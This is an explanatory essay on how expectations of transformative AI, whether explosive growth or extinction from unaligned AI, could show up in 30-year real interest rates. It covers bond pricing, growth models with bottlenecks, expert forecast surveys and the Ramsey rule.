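# Powerful AI, economic growth and the 30-year real interest rate

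## What real interest rates are and why AI might move them

The real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation. Economic models usually tie it to what people expect of the future. Someone who expects to be far richer in thirty years, or who doubts that anyone will be alive by then, has little reason to save today, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay higher rates. Artificial intelligence might bring about either future, so some economists have proposed using the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds to gauge what investors expect from AI.

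These yields have risen recently. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported for Reuters in August that market measures of inflation-adjusted borrowing costs had reached their highest in more than a decade across major economies, while AI companies and governments were selling more bonds. It is harder to tell whether the rise is evidence that people expect AI to transform the economy, and the answer depends on some basic facts about interest rates and bonds.

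### Nominal and real rates

Suppose Anna lends $100 for a year at 5% and gets back $105. The 5% is the nominal rate, the return counted in money. Over the same year prices rise by 3%, so a basket of goods that cost $100 when she made the loan costs $103 when she is repaid. Her $105 buys 1.019 baskets, so she has earned 1.9% in goods, which is the real rate. Economists generally just subtract inflation from the nominal rate, which gives 2% here and is close enough at ordinary rates of inflation. If inflation had been 6%, Anna would have lost about 1% in real terms.

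Anna cannot know the year's inflation when she makes the loan, so she has to judge the loan by the nominal rate minus the inflation she expects. This is the real rate that affects decisions to save or borrow. It is hard to observe because nobody can look up what lenders expect prices to do over the next thirty years. Researchers have to estimate those expectations from statistical models or surveys of forecasters.

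### Bonds, prices and yields

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. The borrower, here a government, receives a sum called the principal, pays interest on it at regular intervals and repays it on an agreed date. The time left until that date is the bond's maturity. The bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by paying today's price and holding the bond until the borrower repays the principal.

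An ordinary bond pays a fixed amount of interest, so its price changes when market interest rates change. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in *Bonds and the Yield Curve*, gives the example of a ten-year government bond that pays $2 a year and has a principal of $100. Investors who require a 2% return will pay $100 for it. If they come to require only 1%, they will bid the price up to $109.50. A buyer at that price earns 1% a year, because the $9.50 lost when the government repays only $100 offsets about half of the interest.

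If the required yield instead rises to 3%, the same arithmetic puts the bond's price at about $91.50. A 30-year bond with the same $2 payment would fall further, to about $80, because its owner would receive below-market interest for thirty years. Prices can fall this way even when the borrower is financially sound. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US markets regulator, warns savers that even US Treasury bonds carry this risk.

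This is also how investors' expectations affect yields. An investor who becomes convinced that interest rates will be much higher in the 2040s does not want to own a bond that pays today's rate until 2056. If enough investors agree and sell, the bond's price falls and its yield rises, long before the rate increase they expect.

Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, are US government bonds whose principal follows the consumer price index. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the government sells them with maturities of 5, 10 and 30 years and pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal, so the interest payments also rise with prices. Because these adjustments compensate investors for inflation separately, the yield at which TIPS trade is already a real yield.

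### What sets an interest rate

An interest rate balances the supply of saving against the demand for investment. Households supply funds when they put off spending. Firms demand funds to build factories or data centres, and governments demand them when they spend more than they raise in taxes. A smaller supply of savings pushes up the interest rate, just as a smaller supply of apples pushes up their price. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia and one of the originators of the claim about AI, made this comparison in a podcast interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Greater demand for funds also raises the rate. Halperin's example was a recent bond of about $27 billion from Facebook's owner, Meta, which is one of several firms borrowing heavily to build computing clusters for AI.

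A central bank sets the interest rate on overnight loans, but its influence on the rate for a 30-year loan is less direct. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the yield on a long bond reflects the overnight rates that investors expect over the bond's life, plus a term premium, the extra yield they ask for tying up their money when rates might rise. Suppose investors expect overnight lending to earn 2% after inflation for the next ten years and 5% for the following twenty. A 30-year loan then has to offer a real yield of about 4%, the average over the 30 years, even before any term premium. Otherwise, investors would do better to lend overnight repeatedly. An upheaval that investors expect only in the late 2030s would therefore affect the 30-year yield now, but hardly affect the two-year yield.

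The central bank's choice of rate is also limited over the long run. Holding the rate too low for years pushes spending above what the economy can produce and raises inflation, while holding it too high causes a slump. The neutral rate, or r*, is the real short-term rate that avoids both. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, define it as the short-term real return that would prevail without temporary disturbances. It fell for decades before the pandemic, and the explanations they collect from earlier research all work through saving or investment: slower productivity growth, ageing populations, cheaper capital goods and heavy precautionary saving in emerging economies. Since 2020, many estimates for the United States have risen by roughly one percentage point.

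### The claim about AI

The claim that AI should move long-term rates goes back to January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published it as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose readers include many people worried about the risks of AI. Their subject was transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on human life is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Such a technology, they argued, would either make the economy grow very fast or, if its goals did not match human ones, threaten to kill everyone. In the first case people will be rich later and may as well spend now, while they are comparatively poor. In the second, nobody will be around to use the savings. People who see either future coming save less, and real interest rates rise today at every maturity long enough to reach it. (Economists condense the reasoning into a formula, the Ramsey rule,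 which adds people's impatience to a multiple of expected growth.)

Real rates at the time were low. The US 30-year rate had averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%, so the buyers accepted a loss of purchasing power every year for half a century. Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations for such low rates. Either investors thought transformative AI unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years, and other people should take that judgement seriously, or the markets were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates. Within the month, *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) brought the argument to readers of Marginal Revolution, a widely followed economics blog.

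By November the post had become an academic paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, which now circulates in a later version with "real interest rates" in its title. The paper takes its definition of transformative AI from the writer Holden Karnofsky, who wanted a broader term than "artificial general intelligence" because a technology can be transformative without matching every human ability. For its argument, the paper considers two cases: unaligned AI, which causes human extinction, and aligned transformative AI, which causes explosive growth. The researcher Tom Davidson had defined explosive growth in 2021 as growth in world output of at least 30% a year. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 30% it doubles in under three, and after thirty years it is some 2,600 times its original size. Much of what AI might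 plausibly do to the economy lies between these extreme cases and business as usual.

Chow and colleagues restrict the claim to long-term rates because, over a year or two, causation tends to run from interest rates to growth. A central bank that raises real rates too far slows the economy. The effect of growth on interest rates appears only over longer periods, once prices and wages have had time to adjust. A rise in short-term rates therefore provides almost no evidence about technology.

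Beliefs about AI are harder to infer from share prices than from interest rates. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that extinction would make shares worthless while faster growth might raise their value, so the two expectations can cancel out. Even the effect of growth alone is ambiguous, because higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today. Expecting either outcome pushes interest rates up, which makes the signal easier to detect, but we could not tell from a high yield alone which outcome investors expected.

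### The links between AI and a bond yield

A bond yield can reveal beliefs about AI only if several linked propositions are all true, and economists have found reasons to doubt almost every one.

To move the 30-year real interest rate, AI has to be able to change the economy, or end it, on a large enough scale before the bond matures. In the case of growth, it also matters which quantity grows. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues had themselves written that consumption matters more than GDP, because people have less reason to save now if they expect to consume more later. If an economy reinvested all its extra output in data centres, people could not expect to consume more for the time being, although the construction would add to the demand for funds.

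Expectations of growth then have to raise interest rates on balance, and even central bankers disagree about whether they would. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, who expects AI to increase business investment and reduce household saving, both of which would raise the neutral rate. They contrast this with the view of Kevin Warsh, the Fed's current chair, that AI will hold down costs and inflation, which in effect implies a lower neutral rate. In its annual economic report of June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) modelled a case in which the neutral rate first rises, then falls below its starting point because automation reduces the incomes of the workers who would have bought the products. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, growth accelerates from 2% to 11% a year, but the risk-free rate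 drops to near zero. The abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

One problem is that the gains may be unequal. If only a small group expects to become very rich, everyone else may go on saving as before. Chow and colleagues replied that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so the rich minority would dominate. This seems right only to the extent that the future winners already own a large share of today's wealth or can borrow against their expected wealth.

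The quoted yield must also be a fair measure of the real rate investors expect. TIPS yields include premiums for risk and for the difficulty of selling the bonds quickly, which the forum post acknowledged but did not adjust for. Population growth and the length of retirement also affect real rates. Chow and colleagues thought that growth of 30% a year would outweigh all these influences, which seems right for growth that extreme, but the argument doesn't help with a milder boom. Halperin conceded to the Mercatus Center that growth of 5% a year, which would still be extraordinary for the United States, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

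For the 30-year real yield to show what investors believe about AI, they must have a considered view and bet enough money on it to move the price of US government debt. Their view could still be wrong. People who treat the yield as a forecast usually defend its accuracy with the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already contain the information available to traders. The people building AI are betting money too. In a Mercatus Center interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin said people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars on the belief that something like another industrial revolution was close. The 30-year real yield that morning was 2.75%, by his account the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms.

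## How much AI could raise economic growth

Published estimates of how AI could affect economic growth range from an increase of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth that accelerates without limit. The models behind these estimates have a lot in common, and most of the gap comes from different assumptions about what work will be left for people to do.

### When machines can replace workers

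Economists usually explain an economy's output by its capital, labour and ideas. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and other things people have made for production. Ideas, or technology, determine how much people can produce with the capital and labour they have.

Saving adds to capital because output that people do not consume can go into new machines, but those machines need workers. In a textbook economy where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the capital without adding workers or ideas raises output by only 26%. The larger stock also costs more to maintain. Suppose 5% of the capital wears out each year and people save 20% of output. Once the capital is worth four years' output, all their saving goes to replacing worn-out capital and growth stops.

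Rich countries have kept growing anyway, because better ideas make each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the improvement at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. They then consider an economy in which machines can do all the work. In the simplest version, output is

Y = AK + BL

where K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what a unit of capital and a worker each produce in a year. A machine no longer needs a worker, so the millionth machine adds as much output as the first.

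Once machines produce nearly everything, the growth rate of capital is the saving rate times A, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. A is annual output divided by the value of the capital. If a machine produces its own cost in a year (A = 1), people still save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out, the economy grows by 15% a year indefinitely, without any new ideas. If a machine produces its own cost in six months, growth is 35%. But US capital today, with workers' help, produces only about 40% of its own value in a year, which would give growth of 3%. Replacing workers stops scarce labor from limiting growth, but growth is fast only if machines are cheap relative to what they produce or people save a lot. If engineers also keep improving the machines, A rises and growth speeds up. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double in number one year and triple the next.

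Even if machines are imperfect replacements for workers, adding machines can raise output without limit while the number of workers stays the same. This requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be above one. The elasticity is the percentage by which producers change the mix of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is below one, the scarcer input limits how far output can rise. Estimates for today's economy are generally no higher than one, so models of very rapid growth depend on AI raising it.

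Land and raw materials could still hold growth back. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that once production no longer needs human thinking, the bottleneck will be physical capital, which requires metal, energy and space. Trammell and Korinek model a case in which natural resources always earn 5% of income. Each percentage point of annual technical progress then sustains growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital earns only a third of income. They note that resources currently earn less than 5%, and that humanity uses energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But a constant share is an optimistic assumption, because if producers cannot easily economise on some scarce material, its share of income climbs towards 100% as machines multiply, and the material limits growth.

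Consumption, which matters most for interest rates, could also grow much more slowly than the number of machines. This could happen if robots can build robots but consumer services still need people. In one version of this case that Trammell and Korinek examine, consumption's growth rate is a fixed fraction of capital's. If the fraction is a third, 30% growth in capital means 10% growth in consumption. If robots can replace people in services less easily than that version assumes, consumption grows hardly faster than now, however many robots there are.

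### AI that produces ideas

Unlike a new machine, a new idea can help every factory at once. But ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that research spending must grow by 3% a year for the stock of ideas to grow by 1% a year.

As long as people do the research, its growth depends largely on how many more people go into it. If AI can do the research, building more chips and laboratories can increase the amount done. The resulting ideas raise output, and higher output pays for still more research.

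Growth accelerates without limit if each round of this loop raises the stock of ideas by a larger percentage than the round before. Suppose that 1% more ideas raises output by 1.5%, after counting the extra capital that people build. The economy then spends 1.5% more on research, which on Jones and Tonetti's assumption eventually yields 0.5% more ideas. The next two rounds yield 0.25% and 0.125%, and the effect dies out. If 1% more ideas instead raised output by 4.5%, the rounds would yield 1.5%, 2.25%, 3.4% and so on, and growth would keep accelerating.

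Growth settles at a steady rate only if each turn of the feedback loop returns less than the one before, and that rate is extremely sensitive to how much less. With population growing by 1% a year, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives long-run growth in income per person of 2% if each turn returns two-thirds as much as the one before, and 19% if it returns 95% as much. Nobody can measure the loop's strength precisely enough to choose confidently between those rates.

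Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out much of this theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018). Jones and Tonetti summarise it as showing that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, though bottlenecks may prevent this. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) puts more weight on the bottlenecks in the same work, describing growth as bounded by the sectors that are hard to improve. Automating research alone is a less reliable route to fast growth than automating production. Trammell and Korinek conclude that it may accelerate growth if many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, but that growth could remain bounded if research has limits that extra researchers cannot overcome.

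Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add that discoveries in one field can speed up research in others. Growth explodes if these links between fields, together with the extra research that higher output pays for, outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assume that AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. Real output cannot become infinite, so the date is best read as the point by which something the model leaves out must have limited growth.

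Some of the most confident forecasts are about faster AI progress, not faster economic growth. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated Will AI Progress Accelerate* gives odds of about 50% that AI's improvements to its own software would be enough to sustain accelerating progress, about 65% for improvements in chip technology, and about 80% for the production of more chips. The piece draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the economists who worked on the six-year simulation, so it is not independent support for that simulation.

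Tom Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, has no special significance in any of these equations. He chose it because it is about ten times the current rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, likewise examines whether AI automation could speed up growth about tenfold. A round multiple is a reasonable way to mark a break with the past, but growth well below 30% would still transform an economy. At 10% a year, output grows nearly sevenfold in twenty years.

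### Bottlenecks

A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. Charles Jones makes this comparison in an essay that Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) discusses. He attributes the steady growth to weak links, which are tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. For example, the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because one kind of seal failed, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

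A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Imagine an economy with two equally important groups of tasks, thinking and physical work, and half of the workers in each. Let the elasticity of substitution between tasks be 0.5, so that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Output is then the harmonic mean of the two:

1/Y = ½ × 1/(thinking) + ½ × 1/(physical work)

Thinking and physical work both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes thinking ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes thinking free and unlimited, the first term falls to zero and output rises to 2, and further improvements in AI can't raise it. This assumes that the people who used to think for a living don't move to physical work. If they all do, and are as good at it as the people already there, physical work doubles and output rises to 4.

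The same model gives very different answers as AI takes over more of the tasks. Here is the factor by which output rises when a given share becomes free, at an elasticity of 0.5 and at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use:

| Share of tasks that become free | Workers stay put (0.5) | Workers move (0.5) | Workers stay put (0.3) | Workers move (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
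| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only after AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

These are also one-time gains, and their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A fourfold increase spread over thirty years adds 4.7% a year to output. Spread over ten years, it adds 15% a year, after which growth falls back. So an economy with permanent bottlenecks could still have a very large boom during the life of a 30-year bond.

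Jones and Tonetti apply the idea to the US economy. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and at an elasticity of 0.5, making all of it free would raise GDP by only about 2%. Work that people could do remotely with a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and making all of that free would raise GDP by 50%, or by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. These figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If the office workers moved into physical work and were equally good at it, GDP would double at an elasticity of 0.5, so the gain depends a lot on how well they could make that switch.

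The elasticity of substitution between tasks is hard to observe. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper bounds because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They also look at computers' share of US business income, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, despite the enormous increase in computing power. We would expect this if computing is a poor substitute for other inputs, because its price then falls so much that firms spend less on it in total.

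This evidence comes from machines that each do a limited set of tasks, and it may be a poor guide to AI that keeps taking on new ones. Jones and Tonetti's own analysis of US history suggests that this difference matters. They estimate that if firms had kept improving their existing machines after 1950 but had never automated another task, the US would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra capital and labour cannot explain. The estimate is fragile, since they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, and they call the measurement "heroic". When they halve the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between how fast machines and workers improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

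The history also explains why the gains from automation can come slowly. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gains come later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

Jones and Tonetti project this process at two speeds. If automation continues as it has in US business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at today's growth rate. If the whole economy automates as quickly as computer manufacturing has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. The fast projection starts with growth of 4.2%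 in 2020, about double the normal rate, so it overstated growth from the start.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to weak links, the bottleneck tasks that limit growth. Critics of the weak-links argument mostly accept the mechanism but question the assumed speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones, predicts at least 30% growth by 2040, compared with the 13% it cites as Jones's fastest scenario, on the grounds that AI will automate tasks sooner than Jones allows. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

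Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that AI's effect on a research field depends on how many of the field's tasks AI can perform, how productive AI is at them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. For example, an AI that proposes a thousand drugs a day will not speed up medicine much if each drug still needs years of trials on patients.

### The case for small effects

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, gives one of the lowest estimates. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Acemoglu found that realistic near-term use of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. He argued that most of the tasks AI could affect were of low value, too hard for AI to do reliably yet, or both.

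Such estimates come mostly from multiplication. If AI takes over tasks that make up 5% of production costs and does them 15% more cheaply, productivity rises by 0.75%. Spread over a decade, that gain is close to Acemoglu's annual figure. The estimate is much larger only if AI takes over more tasks, does them far more cheaply or helps to produce new ideas.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose more optimistic inputs in 2024 and estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. They added that the gains would probably be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas. Estimates from 2025 still differ. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projected an extra 0.4 to 1.3 points of annual growth in output per worker over ten years in the countries most exposed to AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would make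 US GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075.

Some of these estimates are now poor guides to the long run. Aghion and Bunel based theirs on tasks that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could perform with additional software. Acemoglu likewise counted tasks already exposed to AI. Even if these estimates are right about the technology they describe, both the number of tasks AI affects and the cost savings may change over the next thirty years.

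### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed evidence on informed opinion comes from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average. Karger's co-authors included Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, who have both worked on models of explosive growth.

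Respondents forecast US growth both overall and under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
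- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The scenarios did not specify how widely firms would adopt the technology. On average, the economists put the probability of slow progress at 39%, moderate progress at 47% and rapid progress at 14%.

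The median forecasts for annual US GDP growth were as follows, with the two groups of AI experts combined:

| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Rapid AI progress, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid AI progress, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

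The overall forecast of 2.5% is a little higher than the 2.0% typical of official and private forecasts for the rest of the decade. Even under rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast is below the US average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973.

These median forecasts are very uncertain. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth would be below 1.0% and a 10% chance that it would exceed 7.0%. The AI experts also disagreed widely, and about a quarter of them expected growth of 10% or more in that case. These tails matter more than the median for whether AI could move bond yields, because a small chance of very fast growth can raise expected growth considerably.

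### Whether experts disagree about AI or about the economy

People might disagree about growth because they expect AI to develop differently, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Cunningham favoured the first explanation in 2025, writing, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues later tested this by splitting the variance, or spread, of the economists' forecasts for 2030 into its sources.

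About 84% of the variance came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Another 16.1% came from economists expecting different growth from the same level of AI progress, and only 0.3% came from their giving different odds to rapid progress. Karger and colleagues conclude that the economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

The 0.3% accurately describes the economists in the sample, but it is low partly because most of them expect rapid progress to add little growth. Suppose two economists both forecast growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.4% without it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, their overall forecasts differ by less than 0.4 percentage points. If both instead expected 30% growth from rapid progress, their forecasts would differ by 11 points. Among people who take explosive growth seriously, disagreement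 about AI's abilities could easily account for far more of the spread in forecasts.

The scenarios also left room for respondents to imagine different kinds of AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. In an economy with weak links, however, slow robotics could hold back everything else, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about how fast robotics will progress.

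### Why the forecasts are so far below 30%

Timing explains part of the gap. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the nearer growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, so even in the rapid scenario much of that period comes before AI reaches its full abilities. Timing cannot explain the 3.5% forecast for the late 2040s, because firms would by then have had at least fifteen years to adopt the technology.

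The rapid scenario also requires less of AI than the explosive models do. AI that surpasses people at most tasks may still be unable to do some important work, and AI that costs as much as a worker saves no money at first. Explosive growth requires machines that can do nearly everything, including building more machines, and that keep getting cheaper. Even Erdil and Besiroglu, whose review sets out the arguments for explosive growth, put its chance at about 50% by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

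In their written explanations, the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as an obstacle to growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. The economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, adds that some economists doubted any developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has. Others thought people leaving the workforce would reduce output. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

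Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little growth by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050. The economists expected generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050 under rapid progress. Their growth forecasts for that scenario imply that GDP in 2050 would be only 25% larger than in their overall forecast. In the task model, making half of all tasks free raises output by about 35%, even if the elasticity is 0.3 and nobody changes jobs. The median economist must therefore expect AI to remain fairly expensive, to help people without replacing them, or to face obstacles that the task model omits.

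Karger and colleagues suggest that their survey may have anchored respondents too strongly to the past, because the screens on which they made their forecasts prominently displayed historical data. They also compared their results with those of a separate panel of experts, who answered a shorter version in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but expected growth of only 3.0% by 2030 and 4.0% by 2050 if progress was rapid.

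## How expected growth and extinction risk raise interest rates

Forecasts of annual economic growth with very capable AI range from 3% or 4%, the median answers from economists, to 30% or more. Each forecast implies an interest rate, because how much people save depends partly on how rich they expect to be later.

Suppose Anna earns $50,000 this year and has signed a contract for a job that pays $100,000 next year. An extra $1,000 would help her more now than next year, when she can already afford what she needs most. So she would like to borrow against the new salary and spend about $75,000 in each year. Economists call this consumption smoothing. The same motive leads students to borrow and people in their fifties to save.

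If only one person expects a raise, she can borrow against it from someone close to retirement, and the interest rate will hardly move. If everyone expects their income to double, nearly everyone wants to borrow and few people want to lend. But they can't all spend the extra income early, because the goods it would buy haven't been produced yet, so the interest rate has to rise until people are willing to consume only what the economy produces now.

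### From one loan to the Ramsey rule

We can use a small loan to work out how far the rate has to rise. Suppose Anna consumes slightly less this year, lends what she saved for a year at the real rate r, and then consumes the proceeds. Her marginal utility, u′(C), is the benefit of a little extra consumption when she already consumes C, and it falls as C rises. If she consumes C₀ this year and C₁ next year, she loses u′(C₀) for each unit she lends and gets back 1 + r units next year, each worth u′(C₁) to her.

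She discounts that return for two reasons. She is impatient, so she multiplies next year's benefits by a factor β slightly below one. She may also not be alive to enjoy them, so she multiplies again by her probability of survival, s. If the loan is worth more than it costs, she should lend more, and if it is worth less, she should lend less. She stops adjusting when the two sides are equal:

u′(C₀) = β × s × (1 + r) × E[u′(C₁)]

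E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. This is the Euler equation, and nearly every modern theory of interest rates uses some version of it. An individual takes r as given and adjusts consumption. In a whole economy whose output is fixed in both years, consumption is given, so r has to adjust. Chow and colleagues make this simplifying assumption of fixed output when they apply the equation to AI. If the economy can also invest, both consumption and r adjust.

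The equation becomes a formula for the interest rate once we specify how quickly marginal utility falls. Economists usually assume that u′(C) = C^(−1/σ). If σ = 1, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. If σ = 0.5, the value falls to a quarter, and if σ = 2, it falls by only 29%. When people know next year's consumption for certain, putting this into the Euler equation and taking logarithms gives the Ramsey rule:

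r = ρ + g/σ

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, from impatience and from the risk of not surviving. It equals −ln(βs).
- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between years.

Turning the rule around makes σ easier to interpret. It becomes g = σ(r − ρ), so when the interest rate rises by one percentage point, people plan for their consumption to grow σ points faster. If σ is low, people want roughly the same standard of living every year, and only a very high interest rate will make them accept a future much richer than the present. (The forum post of January 2023 writes the rule as r = ρ + σg. Its σ is therefore the inverse of the one used in the later paper.)

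### Extinction risk works like impatience

Survival enters the Euler equation in the same place as impatience, so interest rates alone cannot show whether people care less about the future or expect that humanity may not survive to see it. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, s is 0.99 and ρ rises by almost exactly one percentage point. A risk of 2% a year, which implies a 45% chance of extinction within thirty years, raises the interest rate by about two points.

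One extra point of yearly extinction risk raises the real interest rate as much as σ extra points of growth. If σ = 1, two extra points of growth have the same effect as two extra points of yearly extinction risk.

The comparison with an individual's death is imperfect because many people save for their children. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin limited the argument about personal mortality to people who do not care about leaving a bequest. The argument about extinction does not need this limit, because extinction would also kill the heirs.

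Extinction risk affects interest rates only on loans that fall due after the catastrophe might happen. David Beckworth asked Halperin in an interview whether rates should already be high because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. Halperin replied that the rate would be infinite for loans maturing then, but the end of the universe does not affect a 30-year loan.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, model extinction and extreme abundance as a single event that happens at an unknown date. After that date, nobody's well-being depends on the assets they own, because either humanity has died out or everyone has everything they could want. A bond that pays out after the event is therefore worthless to its owner, so a higher chance of either outcome makes bonds cheaper today and raises their yields.

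Share prices might help to distinguish the effect of expected growth on interest rates from that of extinction risk. *Equity Duration and Interest Rates* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2025) divides changes in long-run real rates into changes in expected growth, uncertainty and pure discounting. Only changes in pure discounting pass one for one into equity yields, which are high when share prices are low relative to payouts. Extinction risk enters the Euler equation as pure discounting, so it should lower the prices of both shares and bonds, whereas higher expected growth need not lower share prices.

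### Why uncertainty lowers the rate

So far we have assumed that growth is certain. Suppose instead that consumption will either stagnate for thirty years or grow by 6% a year, with equal probability, so that average growth is 3%. With σ = 1 and no impatience, the Euler equation gives a 30-year interest rate of 1.8%, compared with 3% if growth of 3% were certain.

This is because the bond's payment is most useful to people if they have not become richer. After thirty years of 6% growth, people consume 5.7 times as much as today, so an extra dollar is worth less than a fifth as much to them as it is now. After thirty years of stagnation, it is worth the same as now. Stagnation has a 50% probability but accounts for 85% of the bond's value to a buyer today. Buyers therefore price the bond largely as if growth would be slow.

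Financial economists describe these weights with the stochastic discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state of the world, divided by that state's probability. In the Euler equation it is β × u′(C₁)/u′(C₀) if people survive and zero if they do not. The price of a bond certain to pay one unit is the average of this factor over all possible futures. A boom or extinction lowers the factor. Hardship raises it, because people value an extra unit more when they have less.

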